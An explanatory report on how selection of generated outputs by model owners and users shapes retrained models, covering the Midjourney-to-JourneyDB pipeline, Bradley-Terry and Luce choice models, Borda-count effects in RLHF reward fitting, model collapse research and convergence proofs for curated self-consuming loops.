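# How selection of model outputs by owners and users shapes what models learn

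## How model outputs return as training data

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other content resembling its training examples. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. This is called the model's output distribution, written p. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). For an image model, the outputs are pictures. When someone asks for an output, the program draws one at random from p, and a prompt narrows the draw to outputs that fit the request.

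Developers train a model on a finite set of examples from an unknown source, adjusting its parameters until the model's distribution p approximates that source, as Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the training examples most probable. A model that fits its data well therefore reproduces the frequencies in that data. If a third of the training pictures show cats, about a third of the pictures it generates will too. Anyone who changes the frequencies in the training data, on purpose or not, also changes the next model trained on it.

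For most of the field's history, people made nearly all training examples, but earlier models now make a growing share. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects several estimates of how much published text involves language models. They include at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, which models processed, and up to 24% of corporate press release text by late 2024, which models helped to write. Somebody decided to keep and publish each of those texts. The paper places this social process before retraining, because it determines what future training collections will contain.

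### One picture's way into a dataset

Every step is visible in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) follows one request, "butterfly going to the bathroom", from start to finish. A user types the request into a public channel on the chat service Discord. Midjourney's bot answers with a grid of four pictures, and the user presses one of four buttons to pick a favourite. The other three pictures stay in the chat. According to Midjourney's documentation page *Upscalers*, the button for picking a favourite enlarged the picture in versions before the fifth; since then it only separates the favourite from the grid, and enlarging takes another click.

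Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, then crawled the channel's public history and downloaded pictures together with their prompts. They dropped every picture that a user had made from another image and stripped Midjourney's special settings out of the prompts. The resulting dataset, also called JourneyDB, includes only enlarged pictures. It holds 4,692,751 images but only 1,730,639 distinct prompts, or about 2.7 images per prompt, so users must often have kept more than one picture from a request or run the same prompt again.

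Sun and colleagues meant JourneyDB as a benchmark for how well models understand generated images, but other teams have since trained generators on it. In *E-MMDiT*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model at the chipmaker AMD on 25 million public examples, including JourneyDB. In *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, Hsu, Wang and Schwing (2026) trained an image generator from scratch on about 36 million pairs of images and text, of which some 4.3 million, or 12%, came from JourneyDB. Models trained on JourneyDB learn from images that reflect the taste of the Discord users. Hsu and colleagues describe the dataset as mainly artistic, stylized images and name this as one likely reason why their model's pictures are further from ordinary photographs by a standard measure.

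Not every developer trains heavily on model outputs. *LLaDA-Image* (September 2026) reports that 98% of its image model's 220 million training samples are real images, and that the early stages of training use no synthetic images.

### The basic terms

The *owner* is whoever trains a model and decides which outputs enter its training data. The *public* is the users who keep, share or rate released outputs and so determine which ones remain as data. In the example, the Discord users are the public, and the team at AMD is an owner that chose to include what those users had kept. Owners can also filter outputs automatically. Ferbach and colleagues mention the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, whose makers used a program that predicts human ratings to pick images, some of them synthetic.

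The *pool* is the set of K outputs that a chooser sees together and picks one winner from; in Midjourney's grid, K is 4. The *reward* r(x) is a number for how much a chooser likes output x; r_O is the owner's reward and r_P is the public's. A higher reward makes an output more likely, but not certain, to win. Most of the literature calculates the exact probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between alternatives.

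Each retraining produces a new generation of the model, and p_t denotes the output distribution of generation t. In a *closed loop*, each generation learns only from selected outputs of the one before. Developers may also add *fresh human data* at each round, which is material the model did not produce. Papers also call it real or reference data. The JourneyDB case is not a closed loop, since one company's model produced the pictures and other people's models trained on them along with millions of images from elsewhere. Theorists study the closed loop because it is the simplest case to solve and shows in which direction selection alone shifts the distribution.

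### Winners without scores

Developers can also train a model on human preferences directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, usually two at a time, and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that preferred ones tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then adjust the generative model to raise the average score of its outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its original output distribution. RLHF requires a record of the rejected outputs as well as the preferred ones, because the reward model learns from comparisons between them.

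In the Midjourney case, the next model receives much less information. Its developers train it by maximum likelihood, as usual, on a dataset that includes the winning butterfly but no score for it and none of the three rejected butterflies. They only download the dataset, so they need not know that anyone made a choice.

A model retrained on the pictures users pick still learns their preference, because the kind they prefer appears more often in the training data. Suppose that half of a model's pictures are paintings and half are photographs, and that users see two at a time and pick the painting three times out of four when shown one of each. A quarter of the pairs hold two paintings, so a painting always wins. Half of the pairs hold one of each, and the painting wins three quarters of those. Paintings therefore make up 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the winners, and a new model that fits the winners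 perfectly will produce 62.5% paintings. It has shifted toward the users' taste without being given any measure of that taste. Ferbach and colleagues call this an implicit form of preference optimization and prove that it is closely related mathematically to RLHF. One practical difference is that in RLHF a developer sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, whereas there may be nobody setting it when models are retrained on the pictures users download.

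### Collapse by chance

*Collapse* here means the loss of variety as the output distribution shrinks to a few outputs. Researchers first described it in loops where nobody selects outputs. In the best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations. They consider sampling error the main one, because each generation learns from a finite number of outputs, which may by chance leave out rare ones. A model may also be too simple for its data, as when a developer fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and the learning procedure may be imperfect.

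If an output has probability p and the next training set contains M independent draws, the chance that the output is absent is (1 − p)^M, as Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A word that makes up one in 10,000 of all words has about a 37% chance of being missing from a training set of 10,000 words, and roughly a one in 22,000 chance of being missing from a set of 100,000. A model that assigns zero probability to words absent from its training set cannot produce the missing word again, so in a closed loop the loss is permanent.

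Riis proves that a word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, so the process has no inherent bias against rare words. Random fluctuations still accumulate, however, and eliminate rare words first. Geneticists know the same process as Wright-Fisher drift, the standard model of how gene variants become common or vanish by chance in a finite population. If nothing intervenes, the loop eventually produces only a single output. Shumailov and colleagues show that each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original distribution, so common outputs are more likely to survive.

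Real networks depart somewhat from the ideal of pure drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several learners with this ideal and finds that neural sequence generators assign a little probability to items they have never seen. They collapse more slowly than drift predicts, but spurious items persist.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated this over nine generations. Later generations got worse at predicting real text. Given a passage on medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. The models wrote their text by beam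 search, which keeps the likeliest continuations instead of drawing at random. This mildly selects for probable text, so the experiment does not test sampling error alone.

### Collapse by choice

Selection removes variety in another way, as the example of paintings and photographs shows. If the same users keep choosing from each new model's pictures, and each model is retrained on the winners, the share of paintings rises from 50% to 62.5%, then to 74%, 84%, 91% and, after five rounds, 95%. After ten rounds it reaches 99.8%. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a model that copies the frequencies of its training set without error, which excludes every source of error that Shumailov and colleagues list. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) also explicitly assumes perfect learning, and its models still lose variety.

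More training data therefore reduces random drift but does not weaken the effect of users' choices. With a million pictures in each training set, sampling error changes the share of paintings by about 0.05 percentage points in a typical first round, while users' preference changes it by 12.5 points. Drift puts rare outputs at risk, whereas selection can make a rare output more common if it wins often enough, and puts at risk those that lose. For example, a style that makes up one picture in 10,000 but wins three times out of four against everything else grows by about half in each early round. Selection also favours the same kind of output each time someone runs the loop with the same choosers, while the output that survives drift depends on chance.

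Riis separates the two forces in the same way for text, using a mathematical model built on short word sequences. In this model, unfiltered reuse gradually reduces the public record to its shallow statistics, but publication rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty can preserve deeper structure. The effect of selection therefore depends on what the choosers reward, and always preferring paintings to photographs works against variety.

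### Where the question stands in 2026

Later work has narrowed the claims of the 2023 and 2024 papers on model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues warned that indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. One team saw an image model's error double over five rounds and then level off, and called this collapse; a second team cited the same figure as evidence that collapse had not occurred. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions still vary, and defines a model as collapsed if its expected error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of naturally generated data. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the prominent scenarios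 assume developers delete all earlier data after each round, which leading laboratories don't do. They do take seriously the loss of rare material, which is the part of the earlier warning closest to collapse as this report uses the term.

Proofs support this more moderate view. For simple statistical models, Ott shows that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers retain old data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data, maximum likelihood can stay accurate even as the real share shrinks toward zero. The proof relies on standard assumptions, and the paper constructs cases without them in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Xie and Hu still call collapse inevitable for models that train on synthetic data alone. This is compatible with the reassuring results, which concern loops that keep some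 earlier data. By October 2026, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* treated it as established that recursion alone does not decide the outcome. The retained share of real data, the size of the training sets and the quality of the first model all matter, and the paper's survey of earlier work lists biased selection among the things that can speed up collapse.

Most of this debate concerned outputs that nobody had selected. Ferbach and colleagues began the study of selected data in 2024 by considering a single selector. They proved that a closed loop ends up producing only the outputs that this selector likes best. In November 2025, Falahati and colleagues added a second selector, with the owner selecting before training and the public selecting after release. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), researchers have since studied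 selectors who are dishonest or disagree among themselves, and models that learn from each other's outputs. That paper itself drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed while the models change.

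## Modelling a choice between outputs

Proofs about repeated selection start from a formula for the chance that an output wins. For a choice between two outputs, x and y, the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The chooser picks x with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where e is about 2.718 and r is the chooser's reward. This works like a raffle in which each output holds e^r tickets. One extra point of reward multiplies an output's tickets by 2.718, so an output with a lead of 1 wins 2.718 draws in every 3.718, or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, while equal rewards give 50%. Only the gap counts, and adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. The users who picked a painting over a photograph three times out of four have a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1. For them, a painting holds three tickets and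 a photograph holds one.

Ferbach and colleagues extend the formula to a pool of K outputs using the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice rule. The probability of choosing an output is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all K rewards. If one picture in a grid of four has a reward 1 point higher than the other three, which are equal, it is chosen 48% of the time and each of the others about 17%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* adds a number τ that multiplies all rewards. A large τ describes a chooser who nearly always picks the output with the highest reward, and a τ near zero describes one who picks almost at random.

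The randomness can come from errors in how people judge outputs, rather than from choosing by lottery. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley-Terry probabilities correspond to choosers who add a random error to each reward, then take whichever output seems better at that moment. The errors must follow a Gumbel distribution.

### The selection weight

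Ferbach and colleagues derive the effect of one round of selection in a few steps. Suppose the model draws K outputs independently from p_t. The first of them is x with probability p_t(x). It then competes with K − 1 rivals from the same distribution, and its chance of winning is its share of the tickets, averaged over the rivals it might meet. The same calculation applies to each of the K positions in the pool, and only one position can win, so the total chance that the winner is x is K times the figure for the first position. That total is p_t(x) · H(x), with

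H(x) = E[ K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals) ].

The E stands for the average over possible rivals. If the next model perfectly fits an unlimited supply of winners, its output distribution is the distribution of the winners, so p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where H(x) is the selection weight.

We can check this with the example of paintings and photographs. In a pool of two, a painting is paired with another painting half the time, which gives it a weight of 2 × 3/6 = 1, and with a photograph the other half, which gives it a weight of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Paintings therefore have an average weight of 1.25, and photographs have 0.75. Multiplying the paintings' original 50% share by 1.25 gives the 62.5% found earlier.

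An output's share of the tickets can't exceed 100%, so H never exceeds K. For example, if each pool has four outputs, a kind of picture that makes up one in 10,000 outputs appears in about four of every 10,000 pools. Its share can only quadruple, even if it wins every time. H always averages 1 over the model's outputs, so some outputs gain share only because others lose it. A higher reward always gives an output a higher weight.

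With a large pool, the rivals' tickets add up to roughly K times the average number of tickets per output. K then cancels, and the weight becomes

H(x) = e^r(x) / E[e^r].

This formula has no ceiling at K. Ferbach and colleagues point out that it also gives the ideal solution of RLHF for the same reward, when the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength 1. Larger pools make selection stronger, as the same starting point of 50% paintings shows:

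| Pool size K | Selection weight of paintings | Paintings after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 69.4% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 73.0% |
| Very large | 1.50 | 75.0% |

In practice, the outputs in a pool usually all come from one prompt. A Midjourney user who asks for a butterfly chooses among four pictures of butterflies, not between a butterfly and a car, so p_t is best read here as the distribution of outputs for a single prompt. If every prompt yields one winner, picking winners changes what the butterfly pictures look like but not how many there are. That number depends on what users ask for and what they later decide to post.

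### Sharing one output at a time

Falahati and colleagues use the same weight for the public as for the owner, and treat upvoting and sharing as a choice from a pool. But much sharing involves no pool. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem gets one poem and either posts it or doesn't, so there are no other poems to choose from and no guarantee that exactly one gets posted.

In a simpler model that fits this case, users keep each output x independently with probability s(x). The number of kept copies of x is then proportional to p(x)s(x), so the kept outputs have distribution p(x)s(x) / E[s], where E[s] is the share of all outputs that users keep. This is the large-pool rule with r(x) = log s(x), because e raised to the power log s(x) is s(x). Results for very large pools therefore also hold when users share outputs independently, without choosing from a pool.

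Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are striking, and that users share 6% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, they share 6 of the 100 striking ones and 18 of the 900 others. Striking outputs make up 6 of the 24 shared, or 25%, so their selection weight is 25% / 10% = 2.5. Sharing rates of 0.6% and 0.2% would give the same weight from a tenth as much data, because the weight doesn't depend on the overall level of sharing.

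Choosing from a small pool with the same three-to-one preference has a weaker effect. It raises the share of striking outputs from 10% to 14.5% if users pick from two, and to 18.6% if they pick from four. About two thirds of pools of four contain no striking output, so users have to pick an ordinary one. Users who share outputs one at a time can share nothing from a dull batch. The upper limit on H also differs. With one-at-a-time sharing, H cannot exceed 1/E[s], which is about 42 in this example, because no sharing probability exceeds 1.

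The match with Bradley-Terry fails for outputs that never survive, because log 0 is undefined. An owner who deletes every picture below a certain score removes those pictures at once, whereas a Bradley-Terry chooser would only make them rarer. The independence of outputs is also an assumption. Posts compete for attention in a feed, and a user may be less willing to share the tenth poem of one kind than the first, so an output's survival again depends on something like a pool of other outputs.

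### Near-duplicates

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing x over y depend only on their rewards, whatever else is in the pool. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption is implausible when a pool contains near-copies. Suppose a user likes paintings and photographs equally and sees one photograph and three almost identical paintings. Under Luce's rule, the user picks each picture 25% of the time, and so picks a painting 75% of the time. But a user who first decides between painting and photograph, and then takes any picture of that kind, picks the photograph half the time.

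This changes what the next model learns. For example, a model might produce 90% paintings and 10% photographs, with users choosing from pools of four. If both kinds have the same reward, Luce's rule keeps these shares the same among the winners. If users instead choose the kind first, with even odds whenever both are present, photographs make up 17% of the winners. So people with no preference between the kinds can make the rarer one more common. For such users, Luce's rule overstates how fast selection removes variety. A user who studies all four pictures for small differences may well behave as the rule predicts.

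Near-duplicates can also mislead an owner who fits a reward to people's choices. In an experiment in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learned this preference, but one trained with four answers per query favoured GPT-3.5. Split votes can produce such a reversal. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4, and they choose among three similar GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. Each GPT-4 answer gets about 23% of the votes, and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A fit that relies on Luce's rule then gives GPT-3.5 the higher reward.

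### One reward for people who disagree

So far r has described a single chooser, but the data usually come from many people with different tastes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if a developer fits one Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's comparisons, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every output, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against a randomly drawn rival. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule.

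Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the average win rate that the rewards predict for each output must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering that output's reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so ranking outputs by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that for this reason Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, effectively uses Borda scores.

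Retraining on winners has the same effect without any fitting. In a pool of two, the winner is x with probability 2p(x) times the average chance that x beats a rival drawn from p. H(x) is therefore exactly twice the Borda count of x, with rivals weighted by how often the model produces them and ties counted as half a win. This holds for any mixture of choosers, whether or not they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

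Adding a third kind of output can reverse the Borda ranking of two others, even if no user changes their mind about those two. Suppose 60% of users rank photographs above paintings above collages, and the other 40% rank paintings above collages above photographs. If the model makes only photographs and paintings, photographs win 60% of the comparisons. If it also makes collages, in equal numbers, paintings beat collages every time and photographs beat them 60% of the time. Paintings now rank first, with an average win rate of 70% against the other two kinds, compared with 60% for photographs.

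*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in simulated training. With two options, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the majority's favourite. When the data included a third option, RLHF gave almost all of it to the option the majority had rejected.

The same arithmetic makes near-duplicates a problem even when people compare only two outputs at a time. Paintings always beat collages, so each new variety of collage moves the win rate of paintings closer to 100%, while that of photographs stays at 60%. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies in this way. They propose giving less weight to outputs that resemble many others. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as the raters, adding near-copies changed the standard reward significantly more than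 the weighted one. The weighting requires a measure of how similar two outputs are, and Halpern and colleagues note that the result depends on which measure is used.

### Strong and weak preferences

A Borda count records how often an output wins but doesn't directly measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and value information on the grant at 0, the other 20% value it at 10, and everyone values other content at 1. The grant information is then worth 2 on average, twice as much as the other content. But if everyone picks what they value more, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave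 the grant out.

Outputs that divide people do especially badly. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave most options a value that everyone agreed on, and gave the rest a high value for half the choosers and none for the other half. An option worth 0.7 to everyone has a Borda count of 0.8, while one worth 1.8 to half the choosers and nothing to the others has a count of only 0.5, although its average value is higher, at 0.9. The rewards they fitted followed the Borda counts closely. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. This is not always a fault, since giving way to a few people with extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

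Siththaranjan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in real data. They fitted rewards to comparisons that Anthropic collected, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the rewards on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward fitted to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the reward fitted to the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for a single reward fitted to both. When the team instead estimated a range of possible rewards for each answer and scored it by the low end, the 25% fell to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

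Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order generally matches the order of average rewards if people's departures from the average reward are random in the same way for every output. But Procaccia and colleagues show that no method can recover average rewards from comparisons in every case, even with two raters, two outputs and unlimited data. For example, if each person compares two outputs only once, a 50–50 result could come from a population in which everyone is indifferent or from one that divides evenly into passionate supporters and opponents.

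Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average reward this can lose. In their model, each user has private rewards between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how sharply users choose. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 5, a user who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average reward. The bound rises with β because a user who chooses sharply picks the same output whether its lead is small or large.

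For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this limit, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the model close to its starting distribution. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average, and it essentially reaches the limit. These are all worst-case results, and a typical population may lose much less.

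Independent sharing can convey the strength of preferences better than comparisons do. Gölz and colleagues recall an older result that if each voter votes for an option with probability equal to its value to them, the vote count is an unbiased estimate of the option's total value. Similarly, if users share each output with probability proportional to how much they value it, the output's selection weight is proportional to its average value, and a minority's strong preferences count in proportion to their strength. Real users may share outputs for other reasons, such as wanting to amuse or provoke.

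Some groups have no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of users rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the three outputs equal rewards and wrongly predicts even odds for every pair. Falahati and colleagues use the model but cite this limitation among its published criticisms.

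### Reward models with limited flexibility

Borda's rule ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y, but an owner's reward model may not. The model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from an output's features with a limited set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods can rank y above x even though every rater prefers x.

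Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single rater and two features, such as length and accuracy. The rater cares mostly about accuracy and slightly about length. Answer a is much longer than answer b and equally accurate, while answer c is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than b. The rater prefers c to b. But if the total size of the feature weights is limited, putting weight on length reduces the loss most, because a and b differ so much in length. The fitted model therefore puts nearly all the weight on length and ranks b above c. When several raters disagree, the weights stay small even without an explicit limit, because large weights increase the loss on every comparison that the raters dispute.

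More flexible reward models don't reliably solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks with bounded parameters. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity does hold for weighted sums if the two outputs in every comparison differ by the same amount and the differences are spread evenly across all directions. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that owners can improve a filter by choosing more carefully which outputs raters compare.

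These failures concern owners who filter outputs with a trained reward model, and do not arise when a model learns directly from users' picks.

### Noisy and differing raters

The main argument for the Bradley-Terry model is its simplicity. It needs one number per output and gives an explicit formula for H. Some conclusions still hold if the formula is wrong in detail, because their proofs assume only that the choice rule gives higher weights to higher rewards.

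*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to include inconsistency within one rater and differences between raters, by adding a random term ε to the reward of each output in the pool. H has the same form as before, but is also averaged over the noise. For large pools it becomes Q(x)/E[Q], where Q(x) is e^r(x) times the average of e^ε. Without noise, this is the formula of Ferbach and colleagues.

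If the noise has the same distribution for every output, it cancels out in a large pool but weakens selection in a small one. Suppose it raises or lowers each picture's reward by 2, with equal probability. A painting's chance of being chosen over a photograph then falls from 75% to 64%, and one round of choices between two pictures raises the share of paintings from 50% to 57%, instead of to 62.5%. In a very large pool, the share still rises to 75%.

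Noise that differs between outputs can favour divisive ones. If one output has a reward of 0 for everyone and another has a reward of +2 or −2 with equal odds, each wins half of their direct comparisons. In a large pool, the divisive output has 3.8 times the selection weight of the other, because e^2 is about 7.4 and high rewards dominate the average of e^ε. Divisiveness, which Borda's rule penalises, can therefore become an advantage when the pool is large.

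In this extension, Zhao and colleagues draw the noise independently for each output in the pool, as if a different person judged every picture, but a real user applies the same taste to the whole grid. Suppose half of the users give cat pictures nine tickets and dog pictures one, the other half do the reverse, and 90% of the model's pictures show cats. In a large pool, the cat lovers pick a dog about 1% of the time and the dog lovers pick one 50% of the time, so dogs make up 10% of the pool but 26% of the winners. With independent noise, cats and dogs both hold five tickets on average, and dogs stay at 10%. The gap between the two results widens when the choice is repeated. The extension therefore suits careless or inconsistent raters better than a public divided into groups with different tastes.

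## What repeated selection by one chooser does

In a closed loop, the selection formula applies again in every generation:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H_t(x).

The chooser's reward stays the same, but an output's selection weight changes because the chooser compares the output with others from the current model. As the better outputs become more common, the chooser more often compares them with each other, and their weight falls towards 1.

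The table shows how the share of the better output grows when a model starts out making two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 1. The figures are this report's own calculation and assume unlimited data and perfect learning.

| Round | Pools of 2 | Pools of 4 | Very large pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61.6% | 67.8% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 88.1% |
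| 3 | 81.7% | 91.1% | 95.3% |

With very large pools, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better output by 2.718. Change is slower with pairs. The better output's share grows by about 46% a round while it is still rare, and once it dominates, the worse output's share shrinks by about 46% a round. After ten rounds, the worse output makes up 0.3% of the total with pairs and 0.005% with very large pools. Even if the better output starts at one in a million, it passes 50% in round 14 with very large pools and in round 36 with pairs.

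### Why the average reward keeps rising

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, the number of raffle tickets per output, never falls from one round to the next. To see why, suppose a pool contains a painting with three tickets and a photograph with one. They average two tickets, but the painting wins three times out of four, so the winner averages 2.5, a gain of 0.5. Two paintings with three tickets each would produce no gain. In general, a pair with a and b tickets gains (a − b)² / (2(a + b)), so the gain comes entirely from the difference in their ticket counts.

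Averaged over all the pools a model might produce, these squared differences add up to a multiple of the variance. The resulting guarantee is

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^r*,

where r* is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model can produce. In the example with a reward gap of 1, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.136 tickets in the first round of pairs, and the actual gain is 0.199. For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues prove that the gain is at least the variance divided by the current average. In the example this comes to 0.397, which is exactly the gain.

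Biologists know this relation as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, with reproductive success in place of tickets. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives it from the more general Price equation. In that equation, selection changes the average of any trait in proportion to the trait's covariance with fitness. In the closed loop, the selection weight replaces fitness. A trait can therefore spread even if nobody selects for it. If paintings tend to have brighter colours than photographs, and users pick paintings for their brushwork, the pictures also get brighter.

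In the biological version, average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low, because mutations can undo what selection has gained. Copying errors during training would have the same effect in the loop, but Ferbach and colleagues exclude them from their proof by assuming perfect learning.

### Where the loop ends

The average of e^r cannot rise above e^r*, and every round raises it by at least a fixed fraction of that round's variance. The variances of all rounds therefore have a finite sum, so the variance must shrink to zero.

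That alone would allow the loop to get stuck on mediocre outputs that all have the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that the share of outputs with rewards within any given distance of the maximum never falls. As long as the average reward is clearly below the maximum, these outputs keep the variance in reward above some fixed level, so the average keeps rising. The average therefore approaches the maximum. The loop stops changing the model only when all its outputs have the same reward.

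The theorem also states which outputs remain. Because H depends only on an output's reward, outputs with equal rewards grow or shrink by the same factor and keep their proportions. If two styles tie for the best reward and make up 3% and 1% of the first model's outputs, they end at 75% and 25%. In general, the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the best-rewarded outputs:

p*(x) = p_0(x) / P_0(best) if r(x) = r*, and 0 otherwise,

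where P_0(best) is the share of best-rewarded outputs at the start. Selection thus removes every difference that the chooser cares about and leaves the others alone. A chooser who only wants the picture to show an airplane would end up with nothing but airplanes, but with the same mixture of airplanes as before.

This result has several premises:

- **Perfect learning.** Each model reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly, from unlimited data. With finite data, random drift would eventually eliminate all but one of the tied outputs.
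- **A fixed reward.** The same taste governs every round, which was the usual assumption before *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.
- **Some initial mass on the best outputs.** The first model must already produce them with positive probability. The loop can make a rare output common, but it cannot invent one. If the first model comes arbitrarily close to the top reward without ever reaching it, the average still approaches the maximum, but the distribution keeps narrowing around the top instead of settling on p*.
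- **No fresh human data.** Ferbach and colleagues prove separate theorems for loops that receive some.

Zhao and colleagues reach the same kind of limit for noisy raters, where the surviving outputs are those with the highest noise-averaged number of tickets, Q. They also show that without fresh data the limit is unstable, since a small change in the reward can completely change the final distribution. For example, two outputs with equal rewards stay at 50% each, but with a reward gap of 0.01 the better one eventually reaches 100%. With very large pools, it has only 52.5% after ten rounds and needs about 460 rounds to reach 99%. The theorem therefore gives the direction of change, but when rewards differ only slightly, reaching its final state may take far more generations than is realistic.

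### Experiments with trained networks

Real networks learn imperfectly from finite data, so Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on several of them. In the simplest experiment, the data were points in eight separate Gaussian clusters, and the generator was a small diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data. The reward was highest within 1 unit of the centre of one cluster and fell by 10 for each unit beyond that. In a pairwise choice, a point inside this circle was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as a point one unit outside it. In each round, the model generated 10,000 points, and pairwise choices kept 5,000 of them.

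The model collapsed to the favoured cluster within five rounds of training, the first of which used real data. This is about as fast as the theory predicts. If the eight clusters start equally common and the favoured one wins nearly every comparison, its share rises from 12.5% to roughly 88% in four rounds of selection. The reward was deliberately given a flat top so that the model could converge to a whole disc of equally good points, since a single peak would have narrowed it towards one point.

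A second experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each of ten rounds, the current model then generated 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. The reward was five times the probability that a separate image classifier gave to "airplane", so an unmistakable airplane was about 148 times as likely to be chosen as an unmistakable cat in the same draw. The share of airplanes rose until the model produced almost nothing else, and the average reward rose in every round.

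The speed of this takeover is harder to compare with the theory because the paper does not state the pool size. If the classifier were always certain, the share of airplanes would rise from 10% to 94% in one round with very large pools, and to 96% in five rounds with pools of two. Either would fit within the ten rounds.

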